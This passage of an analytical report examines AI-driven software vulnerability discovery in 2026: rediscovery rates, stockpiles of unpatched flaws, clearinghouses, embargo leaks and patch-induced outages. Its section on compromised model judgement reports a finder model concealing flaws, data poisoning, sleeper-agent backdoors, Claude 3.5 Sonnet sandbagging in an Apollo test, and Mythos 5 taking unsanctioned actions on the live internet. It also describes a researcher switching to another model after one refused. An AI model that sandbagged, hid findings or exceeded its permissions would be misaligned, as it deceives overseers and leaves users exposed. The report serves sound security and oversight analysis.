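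Part of the gap may come from how RAND summarised its data. If flaws became public at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13% would become public each year, which is close to the figure from Herr and colleagues. Ablon's survival estimate is that a quarter were gone in about a year and a half. A median over yearly windows gives no extra weight to a year in which many flaws came out at once, so it could make the yearly rate look low. The survival estimate may also include flaws that BUSBY gave up.

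Even so, the two samples differ in a way that would produce a gap without any error. The public records contain only flaws that somebody found and reported, so easy flaws are overrepresented. BUSBY's sample contained flaws that a skilled group had found but the public had not yet found. In the program with 1,000 flaws, a second run of the model would repeat 87% of the first run's findings overall, but only 8% of its findings among the hard flaws. Estimates for the same program could therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending on whether they covered all the flaws or only the hard ones.

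RAND's result is more useful here. The lower its true rediscovery rate, the worse for defenders, because a low rate means that one capable group kept finding flaws that vendors, bounty hunters and public researchers all missed for years. So at least one group could find what defenders missed even before AI finders existed.

Neither study observed attackers working in secret. Ablon calls the overlap between the flaws a government keeps secret and those its adversaries know about "a big unknown". Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly criticizes RAND for measuring how often zero-days become public, when critics of government secrecy mostly worry about hostile agencies finding them. (VEP is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, by which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw.) The closest to direct evidence is a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency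 (NSA). Herr and colleagues note that other parties had already found one of five serious flaws in it, a rate of 20% in a small, non-random sample.

### What AI does to these rates

Widely shared models have almost certainly raised the rediscovery rate for flaws that the models find easily. In a May 2026 complaint about duplicate reports, Torvalds told people who find a bug with AI tools that "the chances are somebody else found it too" (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). He concluded that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wastes everybody's time. He gave no rate, and the people filing duplicates were mostly trying to help, but attackers can rent many of the same tools. Herr and colleagues made this point about fuzzers in 2017, arguing that malicious parties are more likely to be using a search tool when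 it is widely available.

For easy flaws, an embargo now protects less than it used to, and a quick patch matters more. But if a model finds a hard flaw in only 8% of its runs, two users will rarely both find it, and if the model never finds the flaw, wider use of that model won't help. The rediscovery rate for hard flaws could even fall if people stop searching by other methods. A 2026 study of rediscovery might well report an average far higher than 12.7%, but that average would be of very little use for identifying blind spots.

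Using AI to find vulnerabilities has probably also hurt some attackers. Groups like BUSBY collect long-lived flaws in important software, such as those Mythos found in FFmpeg and OpenBSD. Each time a maintainer patched a flaw that a model found, some agency may have lost a working attack, but only the agencies know how many they have lost.

### Whether the flaws can run out

Patching a flaw leaves attackers with fewer to use if software has a limited number, but barely hinders them if the supply is practically endless. Eric Rescorla took the pessimistic view in his 2005 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, questioning whether looking for vulnerabilities is worth the effort and doubting that finding and patching them did much good in the long run. He cited earlier arguments that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone.

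Rediscovery rates bear on this dispute because they can be used to estimate how many flaws a program has. Suppose two people each find 100 flaws at random in a program that has N. On average, the second person will also find 100/N of the first person's flaws. A rediscovery rate of 10% therefore implies 1,000 flaws, and fixing 100 of them removes a tenth of what an attacker could use. A rate of 1% implies 10,000 flaws, and fixing 100 removes only a hundredth. Andy Ozment used this kind of evidence against Rescorla, citing Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which just under 8% of flaws had more than one credited finder. That rate is too high for the supply of flaws to be endless.

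Like the fish-counting estimate, this calculation underestimates how many flaws remain in a program when some are hard to find. A low rate is also ambiguous. Ablon suggests that BUSBY's flaws last a long time either because flaws are dense, so disclosing one protects users only modestly, or because they are hard to find, so others are unlikely to find the same one. Prices offer some evidence of scarcity. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), RAND's press summary, attributes little of a zero-day exploit's price to labour and most of it to the exploit's inherent value, a lack of supply and other factors. But buyers pay for working attacks on software they care about, and those can be scarce even when ordinary flaws are plentiful.

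The Linux kernel is now the most closely watched test of depletion. It has about 40 million lines of code, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". In November 2026, however, Linus Torvalds was encouraged by news from Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of eBPF, which runs small sandboxed programs inside the kernel. Starovoitov had told him that eBPF fixes were coming in faster than new reports. Torvalds called this "lovely if true", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point, but that the situation "may" be starting to improve.

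The Register went further than Torvalds and suggested that the worst was over. A backlog shrinks when fixes outpace reports, which can happen because maintainers work faster, even if reports keep arriving at the same rate. If reports do fall, the models may be running out of flaws they can find, as in the example after five runs.

A better test would be to scan eBPF's code with a finder that works quite differently from the earlier ones. If it found almost nothing, that would be good evidence that the code had few flaws left. AISLE's later finds in curl showed that flaws remained there after the Mythos scan. The stock of flaws can also run out only if developers fix them faster than they add new ones, and the kernel's code changes with every release.

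### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published the most specific account of attackers' AI tools. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use agentic frameworks, software that lets a model plan and carry out an attack. Developers wrote these frameworks for authorised break-in tests. The most prominent in November was Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon.

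Attackers mostly run these frameworks on cheap open-weight models or on commercial models they buy access to from illegal resellers. The resold models may be the same ones defenders use. The open-weight models may differ a little more from the defenders' models, as the self-hosted models did in the WordPress test.

This hardly matters for now, because the attackers aren't relying on overlooked flaws in code. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Its examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which a model can find in minutes. It thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. AI makes the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Cisco's Talos unit also reported slower growth in exploited flaws, which suggests that attackers have not kept pace with discovery.

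In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) added that nobody had yet seen attacks rise in line with the record number of patches. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still true on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC said its "marked rise" in attacks had begun in September. Victims may take weeks to notice and report a break-in, which would explain the delay, and attacks can also rise more slowly than patches.

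Incident reports are biased toward attacks that get noticed. The NCSC notes that the current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. An attacker who uses an unknown flaw once, against a single target, makes much less noise. The reports are therefore a good guide to what most attackers do, but not to what the best attackers can do.

A test from the start of December, discussed in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), gives a better idea of what the best tools can do. The UK's AI Security Institute builds practice networks for models to attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the hardest one, which had no planted flaw. The models must have exploited weaknesses the builders didn't intend. An attacker with such a model could do the same to a real network, but a defender with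 access to the same model could run it on the network first.

### Neglected software and capable states

That option helps only if someone uses it. If nobody has ever scanned the program with 1,000 flaws, an attacker needs no special method, because one run of an ordinary model will find 800 of them. That is fifteen times as many as the different method could find in the patched version. Concentration among providers can contribute to this neglect, because a provider that controls access also influences which software gets scanned, but the flaws left exposed are ones that ordinary models can find.

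Some software stays exposed even after a scan. Ablon calls a flaw "immortal" if it will never get a patch, typically because the vendor no longer maintains the product. Other flaws disappear from the newest version when developers rewrite the code but survive in older versions that people still run. For both kinds, d(x) is effectively 1, because finding the flaws doesn't remove them. Ablon advises attackers to consider both kinds for their operations and defenders to examine old versions still in heavy use, such as those in industrial control systems. A specialist who knows one brand of factory controller may face no competition from AI finders.

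States are the attackers most likely to search differently from defenders in software that defenders do examine. Herr and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to have the engineers and mathematicians to combine several minor or awkward flaws into a working attack. A low-severity flaw that a maintainer reasonably leaves for later may therefore be one that a state needs for such an attack. The NSA's reputation for mathematics also suggests that its collection of vulnerabilities contains a larger share of cryptographic flaws than a random sample would.

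Britain's cyber chief warned in AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) that China and Russia are making more use of AI in their cyber activity. But models from rival companies make similar errors, which suggests that a state training its own model on the same public code as everyone else may miss many of the same vulnerabilities. Its advantage is more likely to come from resources that others lack, such as stolen source code, records of its own past exploits, or staff who have spent years on one target.

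Such an attacker doesn't need many flaws. BUSBY's 207 exploits over fourteen years come to about fifteen a year, and it developed more than 70% of them within a month. An agency that finds a few flaws a year in software that everyone considers well tested, and uses them sparingly, could operate for years without appearing in any incident figures.

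## Single points of compromise

An intelligence agency that wants unknown flaws can search for them for years or steal them from somebody who has already found them. Theft is more tempting than it used to be because a few organisations now hold written descriptions of thousands of unpatched flaws.

An attacker could also target a provider's vulnerability-finding model. With unauthorized access, they could use it to search for new flaws. If they managed to tamper with the model, they could make it overlook the flaws they intend to use, and every customer would get the same falsely reassuring result.

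### How a backlog becomes a stockpile

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source software it scans. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, preserves the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
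| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that in November the company stopped counting many reports that duplicated its own earlier ones. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those will be false alarms.

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number with no known patch tripled. Over those 164 days, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

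Other findings haven't reached maintainers. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. That leaves up to 4,147 confirmed flaws that maintainers may not know about. Some are duplicates or bugs that maintainers wouldn't bother to fix. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay. In May, when 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were waiting, some maintainers had asked it to slow down, according to Anthropic.

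A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker even if its owner, like Anthropic, didn't set out to collect zero-days. One flaw Mythos found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. Until the maintainers patched the flaw, a thief who had copied the record of it could have used it.

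Each record describes the flaw, its place in the code and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic keeps the record private and publishes only a hash, a number computed from the record that reveals nothing about its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the record, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic withholds even the name of the affected project until the disclosure period ends. These measures protect the public list, but Anthropic still has to store the full records, and the outside firms and maintainers have copies of the ones they work on.

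Backlogs also form without AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language that runs most websites, found a critical flaw in PHP in 2024 but couldn't agree on a fix. The flaw was still there in August 2026, when researchers using AI found it again.

### Four earlier thefts

In early 2013 hackers broke into Microsoft's database of bugs in its own products. The public learned of it only in 2017, when five former employees described the theft to Reuters. The database listed serious unfixed flaws in Windows and other programs, and little more than a password protected it. Microsoft compared the stolen flaws with later break-ins at other organisations and found no proof that the thieves had used them, but three of the five former employees thought Microsoft had too little data to tell. The company then separated the database from its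 main network and required a second form of login.

In 2015, Mozilla gave a much fuller account of a theft from its own bug tracker, Bugzilla. An intruder had got into a privileged account because its owner had reused a password from another website. The intruder read 185 private entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already released patches for 43 of those flaws. It believed that the intruder used one of the other ten to collect private data from visitors to a Russian news site.

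The theft from the NSA did far more damage. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools from the agency, including one for a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for over five years. Microsoft had released a patch the month before. In May the WannaCry worm used that tool to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England.

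F5 makes equipment that directs and filters internet traffic for large organisations. In October 2025 it announced that hackers working for a state had had access to its systems for a long time. They took some of its source code and details of flaws it hadn't yet patched. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among them and no attacks that used them. It released patches for 44 flaws at about the same time, and CISA ordered US agencies to install updates quickly.

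Of the four thefts, only the one from the NSA led to systemic harm. The Shadow Brokers had published the tool, Windows was on most of the world's desktops, and many users hadn't installed the patch. A thief who keeps stolen flaws secret and uses them sparingly will hurt far fewer people, though the victims may be very important.

Microsoft, Mozilla and F5 could rush out patches themselves because the stolen flaws were in their own software. An AI provider that finds flaws in other organizations' software can't do this. If someone copied Anthropic's records, Anthropic could warn 680 projects but would have to wait for each of them to respond. The thief would also get flaws in many unrelated products at once.

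### The new clearinghouses

In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) found that industry groups announced at least five joint projects within about two months in 2026 to deal with the flood of reports. The table below lists three of them, along with Gold Eagle, the US government's own clearinghouse.

| Name | Run by | Announced | Flaws it deals with |
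|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | May | Those in open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | June | Those in open-source software |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | June | Those in critical open-source software |
| Gold Eagle | The US Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | July | AI-found flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure |

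Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had contacted the company about flaws they had found using AI models but weren't equipped to fix. A clearinghouse can help by sending each flaw to someone who can fix it and by keeping several teams from working on the same one.

Gold Eagle checks the reports it receives and removes duplicates. It then passes flaws on through VINCE, a platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has run VINCE since 2020 and coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Researchers who find flaws in the traditional way are supposed to keep using VINCE directly.

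When the White House announced Gold Eagle in July, the clearinghouse was already taking in flaws, but officials were still building a system to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. That order is awkward because a store of flaws is most dangerous when flaws are arriving and none are leaving. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government has said very little about how the clearinghouse works. It quotes one critic who said "There's no reason to recreate any of this" and would rather have rebuilt CISA's staff.

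### One store or several

Suppose that each store of flaws has a 2% chance of a breach each year, independent of breaches at other stores, and that a thief who gets in copies everything there. Five organisations could each keep a full copy of all the flaws, or each could keep a different fifth of them.

| Design | Chance that a thief gets something | Chance that thieves get everything | Expected share stolen |
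|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five full copies | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Five separate parts | 9.6% | About 1 in 300 million | 2% |

If each of five stores has an independent 2% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If each store has a full copy, one breach is enough to lose everything. If the contents are split equally among the stores, thieves can steal everything in one year only by breaching all five, which has a probability of 0.02⁵. Splitting the contents doesn't change the expected share stolen, because breaches are five times as frequent as with one store but each takes a fifth as much.

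The chance of losing everything is tiny only if the stores are independent. If they all use the same login service, and a quarter of each store's 2% risk comes from a fault in it, the chance of losing everything rises to about 0.5% a year. That's more than a million times higher than if the stores were independent, although the expected share stolen is still 2%.

Separate parts are also not always safer. A fifth of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch is about 890, far more than BUSBY, the group in RAND's study, used in fourteen years. For a spy who needs only a few good flaws, one part is as valuable as the whole, and separation raises the chance of success from 2% to 9.6%. Separation does help against an attack on thousands of different products at once, the kind of event that makes a risk systemic. It helps more if each part covers one kind of software, such as hospital systems,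 because then a single theft can't expose every sector.

In practice, the arrangements of 2026 are more like giving each party a full copy of the details than splitting them into separate parts. Anthropic, a security firm and the maintainers may all have the details of the same flaw. If they also bring in a clearinghouse and the companies that prepare patched versions for their customers, there could easily be more than five copies.

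Patching speed matters as much as the layout of the stores. The number of flaws in a store equals the number arriving each day times the average number of days they stay. If 21 arrive a day and each stays for ninety days, the store holds 1,890 flaws. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and if every flaw left after two weeks, the store would hold only 294. Halving the time to a patch therefore reduces the expected loss as much as halving the chance of a breach. A clearinghouse that gets flaws patched much faster can make everyone safer even if it's a more attractive target than the stores it replaces.

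### When a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues that attackers with AI agents may need only a hint of a flaw rather than the full record of it. Open-source developers often discuss a fix in public before they release it. This used to be fairly safe because outsiders needed days to work out how to exploit the flaw, but an agent can now do so before the release is ready.

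The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relays Madhavapeddy's report that his website began to receive probes for a type of flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for one such flaw for discussion. This could be a coincidence, because automated scanners try similar probes on most websites all the time. Madhavapeddy's stronger evidence is that his own agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", as quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). Claude Fable refused the task, so he used an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which shows how little one provider's safeguards help when another model is available.

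In Semgrep's April test, two models began to recognise the OpenBSD flaw only once they had the right function, which suggests why a hint is so useful. A rumour that names the program and the type of flaw also narrows the search somewhat. A thief might therefore need only a clearinghouse's index, not the technical details.

The two PHP flaws of 2026 severely tested the embargo system. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both could let an attacker with no account run code on a web server. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) credits the discovery to the security firm Calif, which worked through an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. Another firm, Wiz, used models from Google and OpenAI and says it found the first flaw on 19 August. It reported the flaws on 24 August, and the companies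 involved tried to keep them secret until patches were ready in October.

The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release, when their CVE numbers appeared on public forums. The person who posted them hadn't known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The post contained no technical details, and its severity score was wrong. The PHP project brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, which helped other people build their own. Because attackers had the video as well as the CVE numbers, the episode can't show how far the numbers alone would have taken them.

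Chainguard, the company behind Athena, had meanwhile given its customers fixes before the embargo ended. The PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the agreement (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. However, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came before the forum post, so somebody may have learned of the flaws through an earlier leak or found them independently.

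Whoever was right, the dispute exposes a problem for any vendor-run clearinghouse. A company that sells safe versions of software gains an advantage by shipping a fix before its rivals, but an early fix shows attackers where to look. Broadcom (2026), which competes in the same business, held back its patched versions until the official release, then released them within an hour. It concedes that embargoes are imperfect but calls them the most effective mechanism available.

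Some developers would rather drop embargoes for flaws found by AI. On the oss-sec mailing list, one participant objected that the decision should depend on how hard the flaw was to find. If a small model on a home computer found it, other people probably will too, and secrecy mostly delays the patch, but if Anthropic had to spend heavily to find it, an embargo may still provide useful time. This distinction seems right, because easy and hard flaws are rediscovered at very different rates. However, a hard flaw becomes much easier to find once a hint has leaked, so embargoes for hard flaws need to be short and involve few people.

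### Unauthorised use of the model

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location based on Anthropic's past practices, which they knew from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps to train AI models. Two weeks later they still had access and had used Mythos continuously, though apparently not to attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems.

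David Lindner, head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, which is a guess. A state has more skill and money than a chat group, but nobody has shown publicly that one got in the same way.

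Stolen access to a model is less useful once defenders have used the model to scan and patch their software, because fewer of the flaws it can find remain. An intruder would therefore do best by targeting neglected software, or software whose maintainers have received reports but not yet acted on them. In the second case, the intruder can use the model to find the reported flaws again without stealing the list. VulnCheck raises a similar worry about Anthropic's backlog, asking how many of its findings attackers will discover and exploit before Anthropic reports them.

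Because Anthropic runs Mythos on its own systems, it can cut off an intruder it detects and review what they asked the model to do. It could do neither if a thief copied the model's parameters and ran them elsewhere. The thief could remove the safeguards and search for flaws for years. No public evidence suggests that anyone has copied Mythos's parameters. The harm from such a theft would shrink over time as ordinary models caught up with the stolen one and defenders used them to find and patch the same flaws.

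An intruder can also steal information about flaws in customers' code. Companies upload private code to a provider and get back lists of the code's weaknesses, and the data that Anthropic retains to monitor for misuse adds to what an intruder could steal. Attackers don't always need to break into the provider. Willison reports that in October the security firm Parameter Labs described a way to steal private data from ChatGPT users who opened a malicious link. OpenAI has fixed the vulnerability.

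### When the model's judgement is compromised

Even if a provider keeps its records and its model secure, the model might leave out flaws it should report. Outsiders might have tampered with its training, it might have inherited a weakness from another model, or it might have aims that conflict with its users'.

Such omissions are more dangerous than the same number of accidental ones if an attacker knows exactly what the finder omits. Suppose a finder accidentally misses 100 flaws in a program and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker will find about ten. Someone who made the finder overlook only ten flaws, all of which they already knew about, would have just as many to use.

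Checks that work well against false reports don't help find flaws that a model conceals. A harness can require a working demonstration of every flaw the model reports, but not of one it never mentions. Measuring the miss rate won't reveal much either. If a finder misses 20% of flaws by mistake and conceals another 1%, a test with 1,000 planted flaws will show a miss rate of about 21%, but chance alone moves the result by more than a percentage point in either direction. The test is more useful if somebody suspects that the finder is concealing a particular type of flaw and plants many examples of it.

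**Poisoned training data.** Providers train models on more public text and code than they can fully inspect, so an outsider could plant misleading material there. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number hardly depended on model size in tests of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Overlooking one type of flaw while otherwise behaving normally is a much more complex behavior, and nobody has shown that an outsider could plant it in a leading provider's vulnerability-finding model.

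Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had already produced something closer to the feared behaviour in 2024. They trained models to write secure code in one situation and vulnerable code in another, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Their result makes it less likely that a provider would remove such a fault by accident. But the researchers controlled the whole training process, so the result provides little evidence about how easily an outsider could introduce one.

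**Inherited weaknesses.** Distillation could spread a fault from one company's model to another's. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how much a group of models share weaknesses. The score is the smallest number of different attack inputs that together fool a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models, so a lower score means more shared weakness. With 20 models and a target of 85%, an attacker has to fool 17. If one input fools all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If each model needs its own input, the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

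In a small experiment, 20 different programs learned to read handwritten digits from labels produced by a single teacher program. An attacker then needed noticeably fewer different inputs to fool 85% of them. Each program on its own was about as hard to fool as before, so a buyer who tested them one at a time would have seen nothing wrong. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or a version of Claude Opus also had lower scores than the groups they came from.

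These experiments measured how easily an attacker can fool models with altered inputs. They didn't test whether the models overlook the same software flaws, or whether a planted omission would pass from teacher to student. The results still give buyers a reason to ask which model a finder learned from. If two vendors distilled their finders from the same teacher, tampering with that teacher might affect both.

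A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Some people worry that such a model might find a serious flaw and not report it, perhaps because the flaw could later help it or a copy of it escape control. Models have hidden their abilities in artificial tests. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse at arithmetic when its instructions implied that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities.

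Models have also gone beyond their permission during real security tests. In a report that Willison quotes, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two of its challenges in July 2026. The most serious involved Mythos 5. The attempts against real people and organisations failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. Mythos 5 went too far to complete its task, which is almost the opposite of quietly withholding results. There is no publicly known case of a finder in ordinary use recognising a flaw and concealing it, but such concealment would look just like a miss, so the lack of cases is weak reassurance.

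A conventional tool or an unrelated model can protect against all three dangers, because there is no reason to expect it to leave out the same flaws. The provider can also check records of the model's reasoning for signs of concealment, though this depends on the records reflecting the model's actual reasoning.

### Flaws that their holders choose to keep

Most flaws in a clearinghouse are awaiting a patch, and in principle none will stay there permanently. But a government that keeps a flaw for spying has no plan to release it. Under the 2017 charter of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from about ten agencies weigh the risk to users against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The NSA runs the secretariat. The charter favours disclosure in most cases and calls for a yearly review of the flaws the government keeps. In a 2025 report,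 the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but it didn't say how many it had withheld.

The case for keeping some flaws secret depends partly on RAND's finding that outsiders rarely rediscover them. AI has weakened that case for any flaw that a widely available model can find. Officials also have to consider the risk of theft, because the people behind WannaCry used a flaw that the NSA had kept secret before its tools were stolen.

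Gold Eagle brings the two systems uncomfortably close. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the executive order told the Treasury to consult the NSA's director, among others, when it set up the clearinghouse. A company that reports an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle may wonder whether spies will see it first. The 2017 charter generally exempts flaws that researchers report for quick disclosure, which ought to cover most of these reports. But a company that doubts the exemption will be honored may send its findings elsewhere, which would make the clearinghouse less useful.

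AI companies now face similar decisions without any charter. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and said they were withholding their methods. They had told the US government first. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses didn't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's NCSC had been briefed by the US and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

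A weakness in an algorithm is harder to repair than an ordinary flaw because it affects every program that uses the algorithm. The owners of those programs must replace the algorithm itself, which may take years for some equipment, so a ninety-day disclosure deadline would make little sense. If the companies had published their methods, attackers could have used them long before most users had switched, but few users would have had a reason to hurry if the companies had said nothing. Announcing that weaknesses exist without explaining them is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves a very valuable secret with at least two companies and the US government.

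Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so another laboratory with a similar model probably could too. The announcement gives such a laboratory, or a hostile state, a good reason to look. Outsiders can also narrow the search a little because, according to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both companies plan to complete their own switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will take longer, and until they finish, their safety depends on nobody else finding or stealing what the two companies know.

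## Patches that fail together

Organisations that replace weakened cryptography have to change working software, and the change may break it. Every patch carries this risk, so repairs can do widespread damage even if every reported flaw is real and the finders have no blind spots.

Patches can fail together in three ways. A supplier may send one faulty update to all its customers. Many organisations may rush to install many different patches, with too little time to test them. Or one AI model may write the same mistaken repair for hundreds of projects and then approve it as the reviewer.

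### One faulty update on millions of machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Many crashed again whenever they restarted. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

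The update contained new rules for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, one kind of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The missing value had caused no errors before because earlier rules accepted anything in the last field. The July rules checked that field, so Falcon read past the end of the list into memory it shouldn't have accessed. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the rules because it was written to expect 21 values.

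CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could no longer download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Some customers had kept Falcon a version behind as a precaution. That setting didn't cover the rules, so their machines crashed too.

CrowdStrike's faulty Falcon update in July 2024 crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but the harm was systemic because so many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The update didn't patch a vulnerability, but a faulty patch for a program as widely used as Falcon could do the same damage.

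### Many different patches in a hurry

If each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important at a company, a company that installs 100 patches in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one breakage. If it installs 1,400, roughly the number of advisories in Microsoft's October release, the chance is about 75%. No company needs all 1,400, because they cover many products, but any company's risk grows in the same way as it installs more patches.

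Patches can also interfere with one another. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 patches and nearly a million among 1,400, so a company that tests each patch alone leaves most possible conflicts untested. With 1,400 patches, a testing team of the same size also has a fourteenth as much time for each, so each is more likely to contain a mistake.

If thousands of companies are under this pressure in the same months, more of them will have outages. Each outage will have its own technical cause, so no single faulty product will explain them all.

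### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple all had outages.

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed first, and most of its users couldn't reach their mailboxes. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect that made Exchange Online's gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used. That day, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat program had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

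*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to a July update. The update had passed its load tests and run worldwide without trouble for over three months. But the defect made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed for the same reason. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

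The defect dates from July, so a rush to patch in November can't have introduced it. Microsoft's summary doesn't describe the July update as a security fix. The planned maintenance might have included security patches, but Microsoft says the day's conditions would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

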